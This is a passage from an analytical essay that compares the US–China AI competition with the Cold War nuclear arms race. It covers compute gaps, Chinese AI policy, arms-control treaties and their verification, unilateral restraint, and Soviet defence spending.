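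Somala and Bye instead compare how much compute Huawei and Nvidia produce, multiplying the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. They find that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much as Huawei.

| What is compared | Estimate | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | China about nine months behind | Unreleased models |
| Two very large data centres | Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute | All other sites in both countries |
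| Chip production | Huawei makes about 4% as much compute as Nvidia | Other chipmakers, and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle |

These figures are compatible because Chinese companies don't rely only on Huawei; they also rent compute abroad. That helps explain how their models stay within a year of the best while China's chip industry produces so little. If the November rule works, the gap in models should start to look more like the gap in chips.

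Huawei has nevertheless become central to China's AI effort, as Parekh notes, citing The New York Times. China also has plenty of electricity for its data centres. Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) think China's enormous power construction programme could help it narrow the gap.

### What China's government is trying to do

AI+, the national plan that China's cabinet published in August 2025, is mostly about getting people to use AI. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in areas including industry, science, consumer goods and public services. China could win a race to adopt AI with models a year behind the best.

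Chinese developers also face rules that their American competitors mostly don't. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Most of these rules concern political control and fraud. A voluntary framework from 2024 mentions the danger that people could lose control of AI, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down. The rules show that Beijing will accept some delay to keep control of what AI tells its citizens, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept delay for other kinds of safety.

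Mateusz concluded in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and was mainly interested in particular applications. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who complained that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan Project without offering evidence that China planned to seek a decisive advantage.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence than its plans. China left hundreds of thousands of these chips in Nvidia's stock to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate, would want every chip it could get. In raw computing speed, 500,000 H200s would equal about half the compute that Chinese companies were renting abroad.

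A government that expects a long race might behave the same way, accepting slower progress now so that the United States could not cut it off later. Beijing also let ByteDance and Tencent keep chips in other countries, so it was limiting dependence at home more than compute. The H200 decisions are therefore strong evidence against a Chinese rush to superintelligence in 2026, but only weak evidence against a Chinese attempt to reach it in the 2030s. Chinese companies may also try to build superintelligence without being told to.

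### Military AI

Each military cites the other's progress as a reason for its own programmes, at least in general terms. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy warned that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI and could erode American advantages. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of provoking competition between major powers, and said that China's forces risked falling a technological generation behind.

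The American and Chinese programmes developed at the same time, so it is hard to say who started. The Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, in April 2017. China released its first national AI plan that July, calling for AI in defence as well as in the economy. Three months is too short for Maven to have prompted the plan, although both governments had been watching each other's technology for years.

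More recent American policy is less explicit about China. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy never mentions the country and would make sense against almost any adversary. Arbel and Tokson quote its claim that "speed wins" in military AI. Without access to Chinese military plans, nobody can check whether a particular Chinese programme sped up because of the strategy.

Wars elsewhere may be driving military AI development in both countries. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition between the great powers, because they show what works. It adds that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. If Chinese and American generals are both learning from Ukraine, their programmes could grow at the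 same time even if neither country responds much to the other, as Richardson's critics warned.

### Competition between companies

Commercial rivalry explains the pace of new models better than government policy does. The nearest competitors of American laboratories are other American companies. Arbel and Tokson describe these laboratories overtaking one another on public rankings every month, and each would lose customers by waiting. Neither government ordered o1 or R1, and American policy in the months after R1 was too inconsistent to explain a change of speed.

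Chinese companies have commercial reasons to hurry too. ByteDance wants chips to serve its more than a billion users, and would buy them from the United States if both governments allowed it. But the Chinese state is holding back purchases that would help its best developers move faster.

But companies also compete across borders. Meta studied DeepSeek because it was a competitor, much as Meta would have studied a surprising release by Google. Some company heads also encourage the government to see their rivals as the country's rivals. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

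If companies set the pace, an American law that slowed every American developer could also slow Chinese developers by leaving them less to copy, even if it did nothing to reassure Beijing. The effect would fade as the Chinese developers caught up, and their speed would then depend on their own research and chip supply.

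## What slowed the nuclear race: crises, treaties and unilateral steps

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated) estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026. People attribute this fall of more than four-fifths to fear, deterrence, treaties, voluntary cuts and the end of Soviet communism. These restraints worked at different times and on different weapons.

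### The rise and fall of the stockpiles

The American stockpile peaked at just over 31,000 warheads in the mid-1960s. The Soviet one kept growing until 1986, when it held around 40,000, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The first treaties to limit long-range weapons did not stop the Soviet buildup. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table republished by an Indian disarmament campaign, shows the Soviet total doubling between 1972 and 1980.

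Most of the later decline came in the 1990s. It has since slowed, and it continues only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling retired warheads. The number of warheads available to the world's armed forces is rising again.

A falling warhead total does not always mean restraint. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that the United States had built more than 66,500 warheads and dismantled almost 59,000. It had dismantled only about 13,000 of those since 1990 and some 46,000 during the Cold War, largely because newer weapons were replacing them. Better design also reduced the number it needed. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, explain that each early bomb had a fixed explosive force, so planners wanted many types for different targets. From the 1960s, bombs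 with adjustable force let them cover the same targets with fewer weapons.

### Fear after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for several days both governments thought war was possible. Khrushchev then agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

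The hotline is the clearest result of the crisis. One of Khrushchev's letters had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form, while the situation was changing by the hour. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which opened that August. People had proposed such a link before 1962, but historians have little doubt that the crisis persuaded the governments to build it. Leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, and it outlasted the Cold War. It made misunderstandings less likely but did not limit weapons.

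The crisis is also linked to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, but more weakly. In the letter that ended the crisis, Kennedy told Khrushchev that a test ban should be a priority. But the two countries had been negotiating one since 1958, under pressure from a public frightened of radioactive fallout, and the crisis did not settle their main disagreement, which was over how to check for secret underground tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered no more than three. They reached agreement only by leaving underground tests out. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's borders.

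The treaty is still in force, and it ended the fallout from the superpowers' tests. It did much less to slow weapons development, because both countries moved their testing underground. The Soviet Union carried out 715 tests between 1949 and 1990, roughly two-thirds of them after it signed the treaty.

The fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis led to a test ban, but it may also have sped up part of the race. George Kistiakowsky, formerly President Eisenhower's science adviser, surmised in The New York Review of Books in 1979 that the Soviet buildup of hundreds of missiles in the late 1960s probably resulted from Khrushchev's failure in Cuba. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to them again.

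### The war scare of 1983

The autumn of 1983 was probably the most dangerous period since the Cuban missile crisis. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In November NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert.

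Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, but in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interests that ordinary Americans and Russians shared. Historians disagree about how serious the 1983 war scare was and whether it changed his mind.

Accounts differ on how frightened Soviet leaders were during Able Archer, NATO's 1983 nuclear exercise. In a 1990 review, secret until 2015, the president's intelligence advisers took the danger seriously. The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise.

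They also disagree about how much the scare changed Reagan's policy. Beth Fischer (1997) argues in *The Reagan Reversal* that it played an important part. Others point out that he had always planned to negotiate once he had rebuilt American forces, and that he faced an election in 1984. Reagan's diary for November 1983 shows that he had noticed how much Soviet leaders feared an attack, which supports Fischer's view. But the fullest intelligence reports about the scare reached Washington only after his speech.

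The new tone did not by itself slow the building of weapons. The Soviet Union had walked out of arms talks in November 1983 and did not return until March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader. The evidence that fear slowed the race is good for 1963, when fear helped produce a modest treaty, but uncertain for 1983.

### Why secure retaliation did not end the building

Once a country has a second-strike force, each additional warhead is worth less to it. McNamara's figure of 400 weapons suggests that this value falls quickly.

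There is good evidence that this reasoning restrained the United States. It stopped adding long-range missiles five years before any treaty required it to. It did not start again even when the Soviet Union was deploying, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*, about 200 ICBMs a year.

The number of American warheads on alert, however, grew between 1981 and 1989. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States had about 7,250 long-range weapons on alert at the end of 1989, over 2,100 more than in 1981 and 18 times McNamara's 400.

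One reason is that American planners wanted to destroy Soviet weapons as well as cities. The number of cities hardly changed, but every new missile silo was a new target. At two warheads per silo, 1,000 new silos would require 2,000 more American warheads. The United States also kept weapons in reserve, including bombs for aircraft that returned from a first mission.

The Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to worry about whether its weapons would survive an attack. Norris and Cochran estimate that it kept only 15% to 20% of its missile submarines at sea, with a similar share on alert in port. The United States kept 60% to 65% at sea. The Soviet force also relied more on missiles in silos, which were easier to find, so more accurate American warheads threatened a larger part of it. Some Soviet submarines would probably still have survived.

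Being able to retaliate even after a first strike made it easier to stop building launchers and to accept that the other side had more of them. But planners still had no agreed number of warheads at which to stop.

### SALT I: fewer launchers to worry about, more warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to 200 missile interceptors, later reduced to 100. The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

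The ABM Treaty was possible partly because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was eager to expand its missile defences. The Soviet Union had slowed work on its system around Moscow by 1967. Plans to put interceptors near American cities had caused so much opposition that Richard Nixon cancelled them in 1969. He proposed to defend missile silos instead, and the Senate agreed by a single vote. American officials admitted in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) that they could not have got the full system through Congress.

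In *Détente, Arms Control and Strategy*, Gray (1976) cites the view of Joseph Kruzel, a former member of the American delegation, that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had closed off a new area of competition. Gray replied that the Soviet Union may simply have wanted to avoid a race it would have lost because of superior American technology. Both can be right, because a country that expects to lose a race has a good reason to ban it. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

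SALT I is the best example of a limit that left the race somewhere else to go. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it held the two countries to these numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes allowed if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |
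| Total missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Using the option in the third row did not change a country's total. The United States, for example, could have 54 more submarine tubes if it gave up 54 old ICBMs. *1972 SALT I* (1972) also barred both countries from converting silos for light ICBMs to hold heavy ones.

But SALT I did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The US Defense Department published these estimates of the warheads and bombs carried by all long-range forces, which Norris and Cochran reproduce:

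| Date | US strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| January 1978 | 9,000 | Over 4,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The combined total almost doubled, from 8,200 to 16,000, in less than nine years. The department's figures may be too low. Norris and Cochran put the Soviet total at 7,488 at the end of 1980 and 11,540 at the end of 1989.

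The growth came largely from multiple warheads. By July 1975 the United States had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which could each carry three warheads. This could add 1,100 warheads without new silos. The Soviet Union had larger missiles and gained more. At full deployment it had 308 SS-18s with up to ten warheads each, 360 SS-19s with up to six, and 150 SS-17s with up to four. Those 818 missiles could carry as many as 5,840 warheads, though Norris and Cochran doubt that every missile had a full load.

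The negotiators had missed a chance to stop multiple warheads. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them for a year. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* says the United States successfully tested multiple warheads during the delay, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. According to Kistiakowsky, one American agency proposed a pause in such tests in autumn 1969, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly refused.

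A ban on flight tests might have worked, because each country could watch the other's missiles in flight. But once the United States had finished testing, a ban would have preserved its lead, which the Soviet Union had no reason to accept. The 1972 briefing notes presented the lack of a ban in the agreement as an advantage, on the grounds that the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes but "does not affect the things we are doing".

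That advantage did not last. The Soviet warheads that SALT I permitted became the main American worry of the late 1970s. Podvig recounts in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the United States responded with a large build-up of its own.

SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited each country to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers and placed some limits on missiles with multiple warheads. The United States never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both governments still largely kept to its limits for several years. In June 1985 the United States announced that it would dismantle a missile submarine to comply, but it abandoned the limits the following year.

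### From satellites to inspectors

The SALT agreements limited launchers partly because launchers are easy to count. Satellite photographs clearly show silos, which take months to build, and missile submarines in port or under construction. Warheads sit inside the nose of a missile, so satellite photographs don't show whether it carries one or ten.

Verification in 1972 therefore relied on what each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Satellites counted silos, seismometers picked up underground explosions, and radar and radio receivers tracked missile tests. The Soviet Union had long refused foreign inspectors, whom it regarded as spies. But in SALT I it agreed not to interfere with American satellites, which Kistiakowsky took as an admission that complete secrecy was no longer possible.

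This system could settle some disputes. In December 1977 Melvin Laird, a former Secretary of Defense, published an article accusing the Soviet Union of cheating on SALT I. A few months later Secretary of State Cyrus Vance answered with a paper approved by the Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Department. According to the paper, violations on both sides had been fairly minor, and the two governments had corrected them.

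SALT II limited warheads without inspectors by counting each missile as carrying the most warheads its type had carried in tests. Each country could check this ceiling from outside, but could not tell how many warheads a particular missile held.

Gorbachev made inspection possible. In 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises under a European agreement, and let American scientists set up seismic equipment near its main nuclear test site. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, requiring each country to declare where its missiles were and let inspectors count them, watch their destruction and return at short notice to check that none had reappeared. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah, to check what left the factories.

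The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check that it had no more warheads than its owner had declared. Neither country could inspect every missile, but a country that cheated could not know which one the inspectors would choose. If a base had 50 missiles and five of them carried too many warheads, inspecting one at random would have a 10% chance of finding a violation. Inspecting ten would have about a 69% chance.

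### The treaties that reduced weapons

The INF Treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A complete ban is easier to verify than a limit, because any missile of the banned type is a violation.

Supporters of military strength and supporters of negotiation both cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence for their approach. From the late 1970s the Soviet Union had aimed new SS-20 missiles at Western Europe. Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither country have missiles of this kind, and the Soviet Union refused. The United States began to deploy its own missiles in Europe in 1983, which gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a ban. Gorbachev's predecessors still refused. Gorbachev at first demanded limits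 on Reagan's missile-defence programme, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. The treaty therefore depended on both the American deployment and Gorbachev's decision to accept a bargain.

START took nine years to negotiate. It limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, carrying a total of 6,000 warheads. The actual number of warheads could be higher because a bomber loaded with many bombs counted as having only one. Long-range warheads were due to fall by about a third, rather than the half that governments often advertised.

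START mattered most after the Soviet Union broke up, which its negotiators had not planned for. The breakup came five months after the signing and left long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four countries joined the treaty, and all but Russia agreed to give up their weapons. Norris and Cochran report that Ukraine had taken its 46 SS-24 missiles off alert by the end of 1994, and that the last missiles left Belarus in November 1996. Without START, the United States would have had to negotiate all of this from the beginning with four new governments.

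The main treaties limited different weapons, and most have now ended:

| Treaty | What it limited | What it left out | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Still in force |
| ABM, 1972 | Missile interceptors | Offensive weapons | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Bombers and warhead numbers | Expired in 1977 |
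| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and bombers | Most warhead numbers | Never ratified |
| INF, 1987 | Medium-range ground-launched missiles | Missiles on ships and aircraft | US withdrew in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | Long-range weapons and their warheads | Short-range and stored warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range weapons and their warheads | Short-range and stored warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

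Kristensen and Norris point out that none of these treaties required either country to destroy its warheads. A country could remove a warhead from a missile, put it in a bunker and still keep to the treaty.

### Steps taken without a treaty

Governments sometimes held back first to see whether the other side would follow, as Warnke later recommended. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and the two governments signed the test ban eight weeks later.

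The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it showed how small gestures could reduce tension. The circumstances favoured restraint. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, so neither gave up much by waiting, and each could easily detect a test by the other.

The largest voluntary cuts came in autumn 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its nuclear artillery shells and all its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons in total. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush ordered bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and crews had stood down the missiles by the following day.

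Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to eliminate Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and short-range missile warheads, to remove similar weapons from ships, and to take about 500 ICBMs off alert. The Soviet Union did not publish totals, but outside estimates of the short-range warheads affected run to more than 10,000. The two leaders had agreed in just over a week on weapons that no treaty had ever limited.

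They could move quickly because both wanted to get rid of these weapons. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and small, portable warheads were the ones most likely to go missing. Soviet troops were already leaving Eastern Europe, so artillery shells meant for a battle in Germany were of little use. The lack of inspections also saved time, but the United States later complained that without them it could not tell whether Russia had kept all its promises. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia still has 1,794 warheads for shorter-range weapons.

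When one country showed restraint, the other often did not reciprocate. Both countries stopped nuclear testing in 1958 without a treaty, but in 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a series that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States stopped adding missiles in 1967, but the Soviet Union kept building them. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and the Soviet Union made no matching cut, although Carter was also developing cruise missiles to do some of the bomber's work. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and waited 18 months for the United States to join him, but it continued testing.

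In 1963 and 1991, the other government could reciprocate by giving up little, or by giving up something it no longer wanted. In most of the cases where the rival did not reciprocate, it was behind or still had a programme to finish. Unilateral restraint seems to have spread when both governments already had an interest in it, and there is little sign that it changed the mind of a government determined to build.

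### Protesters and scientists

Public protest had its clearest effects on particular weapons. Fear of fallout helped bring about the test ban, and people who did not want interceptors near their homes helped stop the American city defences in 1969. The protests of the early 1980s were larger, with around a million people in New York in June 1982, and added to the pressure on Reagan to negotiate. But huge demonstrations in Western Europe did not keep the American missiles out in 1983.

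Scientists from both countries met privately from 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, where Americans tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would intensify the arms race. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that such contacts influenced Soviet policy when leaders were willing to listen. One example is the American seismic monitoring project of 1986. Thomas Cochran, co-author of the warhead estimates above, organised it with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but Gorbachev had to approve it. The project showed that seismic monitoring could verify a ban on all but small tests.

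### Did the treaties do the work?

Supporters of arms control can cite Soviet missile silos as evidence that SALT I limited the buildup. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 ICBMs a year during the SALT talks, and it stopped at the number in the agreement. Had it continued at that rate for the five years of SALT I, it would have built another 1,000. Kistiakowsky notes, however, that growth had already slowed after 1969, so the agreement probably prevented fewer than that.

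Sceptics reply that the treaties recorded limits both countries already wanted. The evidence is strong for 1972. The United States had stopped adding missiles five years earlier, Congress would not pay for a full missile defence, and the negotiators left out the multiple warheads that both countries planned to build. The governments had chosen to limit launchers, which they cared less about expanding than warheads, so the treaty may not be why launchers stayed level while warheads doubled.

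Even so, a written limit can affect what governments do next. In 1972 neither government could be sure the other would still be satisfied with its missile force five years later. A treaty made new silos a clear violation and protected the satellites that would reveal them, so planners who prepared for the worst case had less to fear, at least about launchers.

A third explanation is that the race slowed mostly because Soviet politics changed. The Soviet stockpile peaked in 1986, the year after Gorbachev took power, and the INF Treaty, the first START treaty and the 1991 withdrawals all followed within six years. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons as the Soviet economy struggled, but he also accepted inspections that earlier leaders had refused. Some reductions came before the treaty that people credit for them. In July 1989, two years before START was signed, the Los Angeles Times'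 *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads* described the Soviet Union as rapidly retiring old warheads, much as the United States had done 20 years earlier.

This third explanation fits the large cuts best, since no treaty before Gorbachev reduced the combined arsenals and the cuts of 1991 to 1996 went beyond what START required. But it cannot explain the ABM Treaty, which Leonid Brezhnev signed and which outlived the Soviet Union, or why Russia kept letting American inspectors into its missile bases long after Gorbachev had gone. Although politics made deep cuts possible, treaties helped them last after the politics had changed.

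### How the system came apart

The treaties ended one at a time. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. That left New START as the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. It allowed each country up to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a total of 800 launchers, whether deployed or not.

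Verification under the treaty broke down before its limits ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the limits. The following month, Russia stopped sending the United States information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States also stopped sharing its own data.

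In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called it a "good idea", but the US government never formally answered, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press' *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026).

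The limits may have survived informally. A few days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to them as long as the United States did. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described the same Russian position in April. If both countries stay within the limits for years, that will support the view that the treaty recorded what they wanted anyway. Less than a year has passed, which is too short to tell, and without inspections neither country can be sure what the other is doing.

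Either country could break the limits quickly by adding stored warheads to existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, told the Senate that Russia could move ahead if the United States started such a contest. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, has pointed out that the United States also has stored weapons it could use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation, warns that the loss of shared information makes worst-case planning more likely. McNamara said such planning led to the build-up of the 1960s.

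The two governments have not started to negotiate a replacement. In August 2026 a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces this statement to Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 meeting. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient" and says the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain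 and France since 2010 without tangible results.

China is now the main obstacle to a new agreement. The United States wants a treaty that covers China's growing arsenal, although Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone. China says the two larger powers must make cuts first. It has about 620 warheads, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia.

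## Does cost stop the side that is losing?

According to a common account of the Cold War, the United States outspent the Soviet Union until the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete. If cost limits an AI race in the same way, the race could end without any agreement, because the weaker country would eventually drop out or ask for terms. The fatigue term in Richardson's equations represents this restraining effect of cost.

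Cost must stop a race somewhere. Wohlstetter illustrated this with a 1958 study, *1970 Without Arms Control*, which supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million to destroy the Soviet missiles. At the prices of the time, half a million missiles would have cost more than the United States produced in a year. Governments want to spend money on other things too, so they would give up on such a plan long before it used up the whole economy.

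This rules out a race that grows forever, but it doesn't show how soon the growth stops. A limit set by cost alone can be too high to make anyone safer. By 1986 the world had many times the number of warheads that McNamara thought deterrence required.

### What the Soviet Union paid

Estimates of Soviet military spending differ by a factor of six. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, compares figures for 1980 as shares of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country produces in a year:

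| Estimate for 1980 | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|
| Official budget at the time | 2.8% |
| Official budget, on the fuller accounting of 1989 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 13.1% |
| CIA | 15.2% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high estimate | 17.3% |

The official figure for Soviet defence spending was a lie. Former officials later explained that it left out weapons purchases and military research, which the government had recorded as ordinary economic spending. Even a complete budget would have understated the burden, because the defence ministry paid artificially low prices. A rouble spent by the ministry bought three or four times as much machinery as a rouble spent by a civilian buyer.

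The CIA estimated Soviet military spending without using the Soviet budget. It counted weapons, soldiers and bases, and worked out what each would cost. This method depends on knowing Soviet prices, and in 1976 the agency discovered that it had them badly wrong. According to Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, the agency raised its estimate for 1975 from 34 billion roubles to between 55 and 60 billion, and from under 8% of GNP to between 11% and 13%. About 90% of the increase came from new information about prices and costs, so the agency had mainly underestimated what Soviet forces cost rather than how large they were.

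Officials and analysts never agreed on the size of the Soviet defence burden. *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in 1989 the Soviet defence minister put it at 3% of GNP in March and Gorbachev put it at 9% in May. American intelligence agencies said 15% to 17%, and the Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned for stronger defences, said 23% to 25%. Harrison also examines a Soviet document that implies about 27% for 1980, but he rates the chance that it is genuine as only slightly better than even.

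Noren, a CIA economist, later wrote a history of the agency's estimates with Noel Firth. In the agency's final estimates, defence spending fell from 24% of Soviet GNP in 1951 to 14% in 1959, then stayed between 14% and 16% from 1960 to 1990. The Soviet Union had the weaker economy but spent a larger share of it on defence. In the mid-1980s the CIA put that share at 14% of GNP, compared with 7% for the United States.

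Only a small part of Soviet defence spending paid for the long-range nuclear race. In 1978 the CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* found that the intercontinental forces covered by the SALT II treaty accounted for a little over 10% of Soviet defence spending, or somewhat more than 1% of GNP. Most of the money went on the air force, the army, the navy and air defence. The agency therefore expected SALT II to make little difference to the growth of Soviet military spending. Counting medium-range missiles, short-range weapons and defences against bombers would raise the nuclear share, but the Soviet Union could have stopped building ICBMs and still had an enormous defence budget.

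American nuclear weapons look more expensive, largely because the best-known estimate counts more kinds of spending. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) estimates that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on them between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars, or about 29% of its military spending. The total includes air defences, command systems and the handling of radioactive waste. Only about 7% went on building the bombs and warheads, and more than half went on the missiles, aircraft and submarines to carry them.

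### Thirty years without a retreat

Cost did not strongly restrain the Soviet Union in the 1960s. According to Noren, the CIA reported in February 1963 that Soviet leaders increasingly understood that the arms and space races hurt their economy much more than America's. The government had just raised meat prices by 30%, postponed tax cuts and reduced housebuilding. But consumers bore the cost of the arms race, the military did not have to cut back, and defence spending grew rapidly for the rest of the decade.

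A country with a growing economy can also expand its arsenal without spending a larger share of its output on defence. In 1971 the director of the CIA told Congress that the Soviet economy had become so large that even slow growth gave Soviet leaders much more to spend. In its 1978 assessment, the agency still found no sign that economic trouble was causing major changes in Soviet defence policy.

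Secrecy probably weakened the restraint further, because leaders can't easily decide that their weapons cost too much if they don't know the cost. Harrison cites a former head of Soviet economic planning, who wrote that until 1988 even some members of the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, did not know the total. Gorbachev recalled that only two or three people had access to the figures.

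One possible sign of fatigue before Gorbachev is that Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in about 1975 and stayed level until 1984, although the CIA did not notice until 1982. The agency's suggested causes were technical delays, shortages of energy and materials, and perhaps a decision to spend less. Noren leaves the cause open. The Soviet Union still bought a great many weapons each year, and its stockpile of warheads doubled between 1975 and 1985. Spending then grew faster for three years under Gorbachev before it fell sharply.

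The economist Murray Wolfson's model, which Harrison discusses, offers a more careful version of the exhaustion story. In it, the Soviet Union needs enough consumption to keep its people loyal, enough investment to replace worn-out equipment, and enough arms to match a growing American threat. Suppose civilian needs take 80% of output at first and arms take 15%. If the economy and its civilian needs grow by 2% a year but the necessary arms grow by 4%, then after about 15 years the country can no longer produce enough to meet all three needs, and it has to fall short on at least one.

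Harrison doubts that this explains the Soviet collapse. Minimums of this kind are rarely sharp. Germany tripled its arms production during the Second World War while its people endured bombing and rationing. Gorbachev also eased the pressure by deciding that the Soviet Union could manage with fewer arms, yet the economy began to collapse in 1990. Military spending must have done harm, but nobody has shown that it was decisive in the collapse. It gave Gorbachev a reason to seek arms treaties, but his predecessors had spent a similar share of GNP on the military for a quarter of a century without drawing the same conclusion.

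### Did Star Wars force the Soviet Union to bargain?

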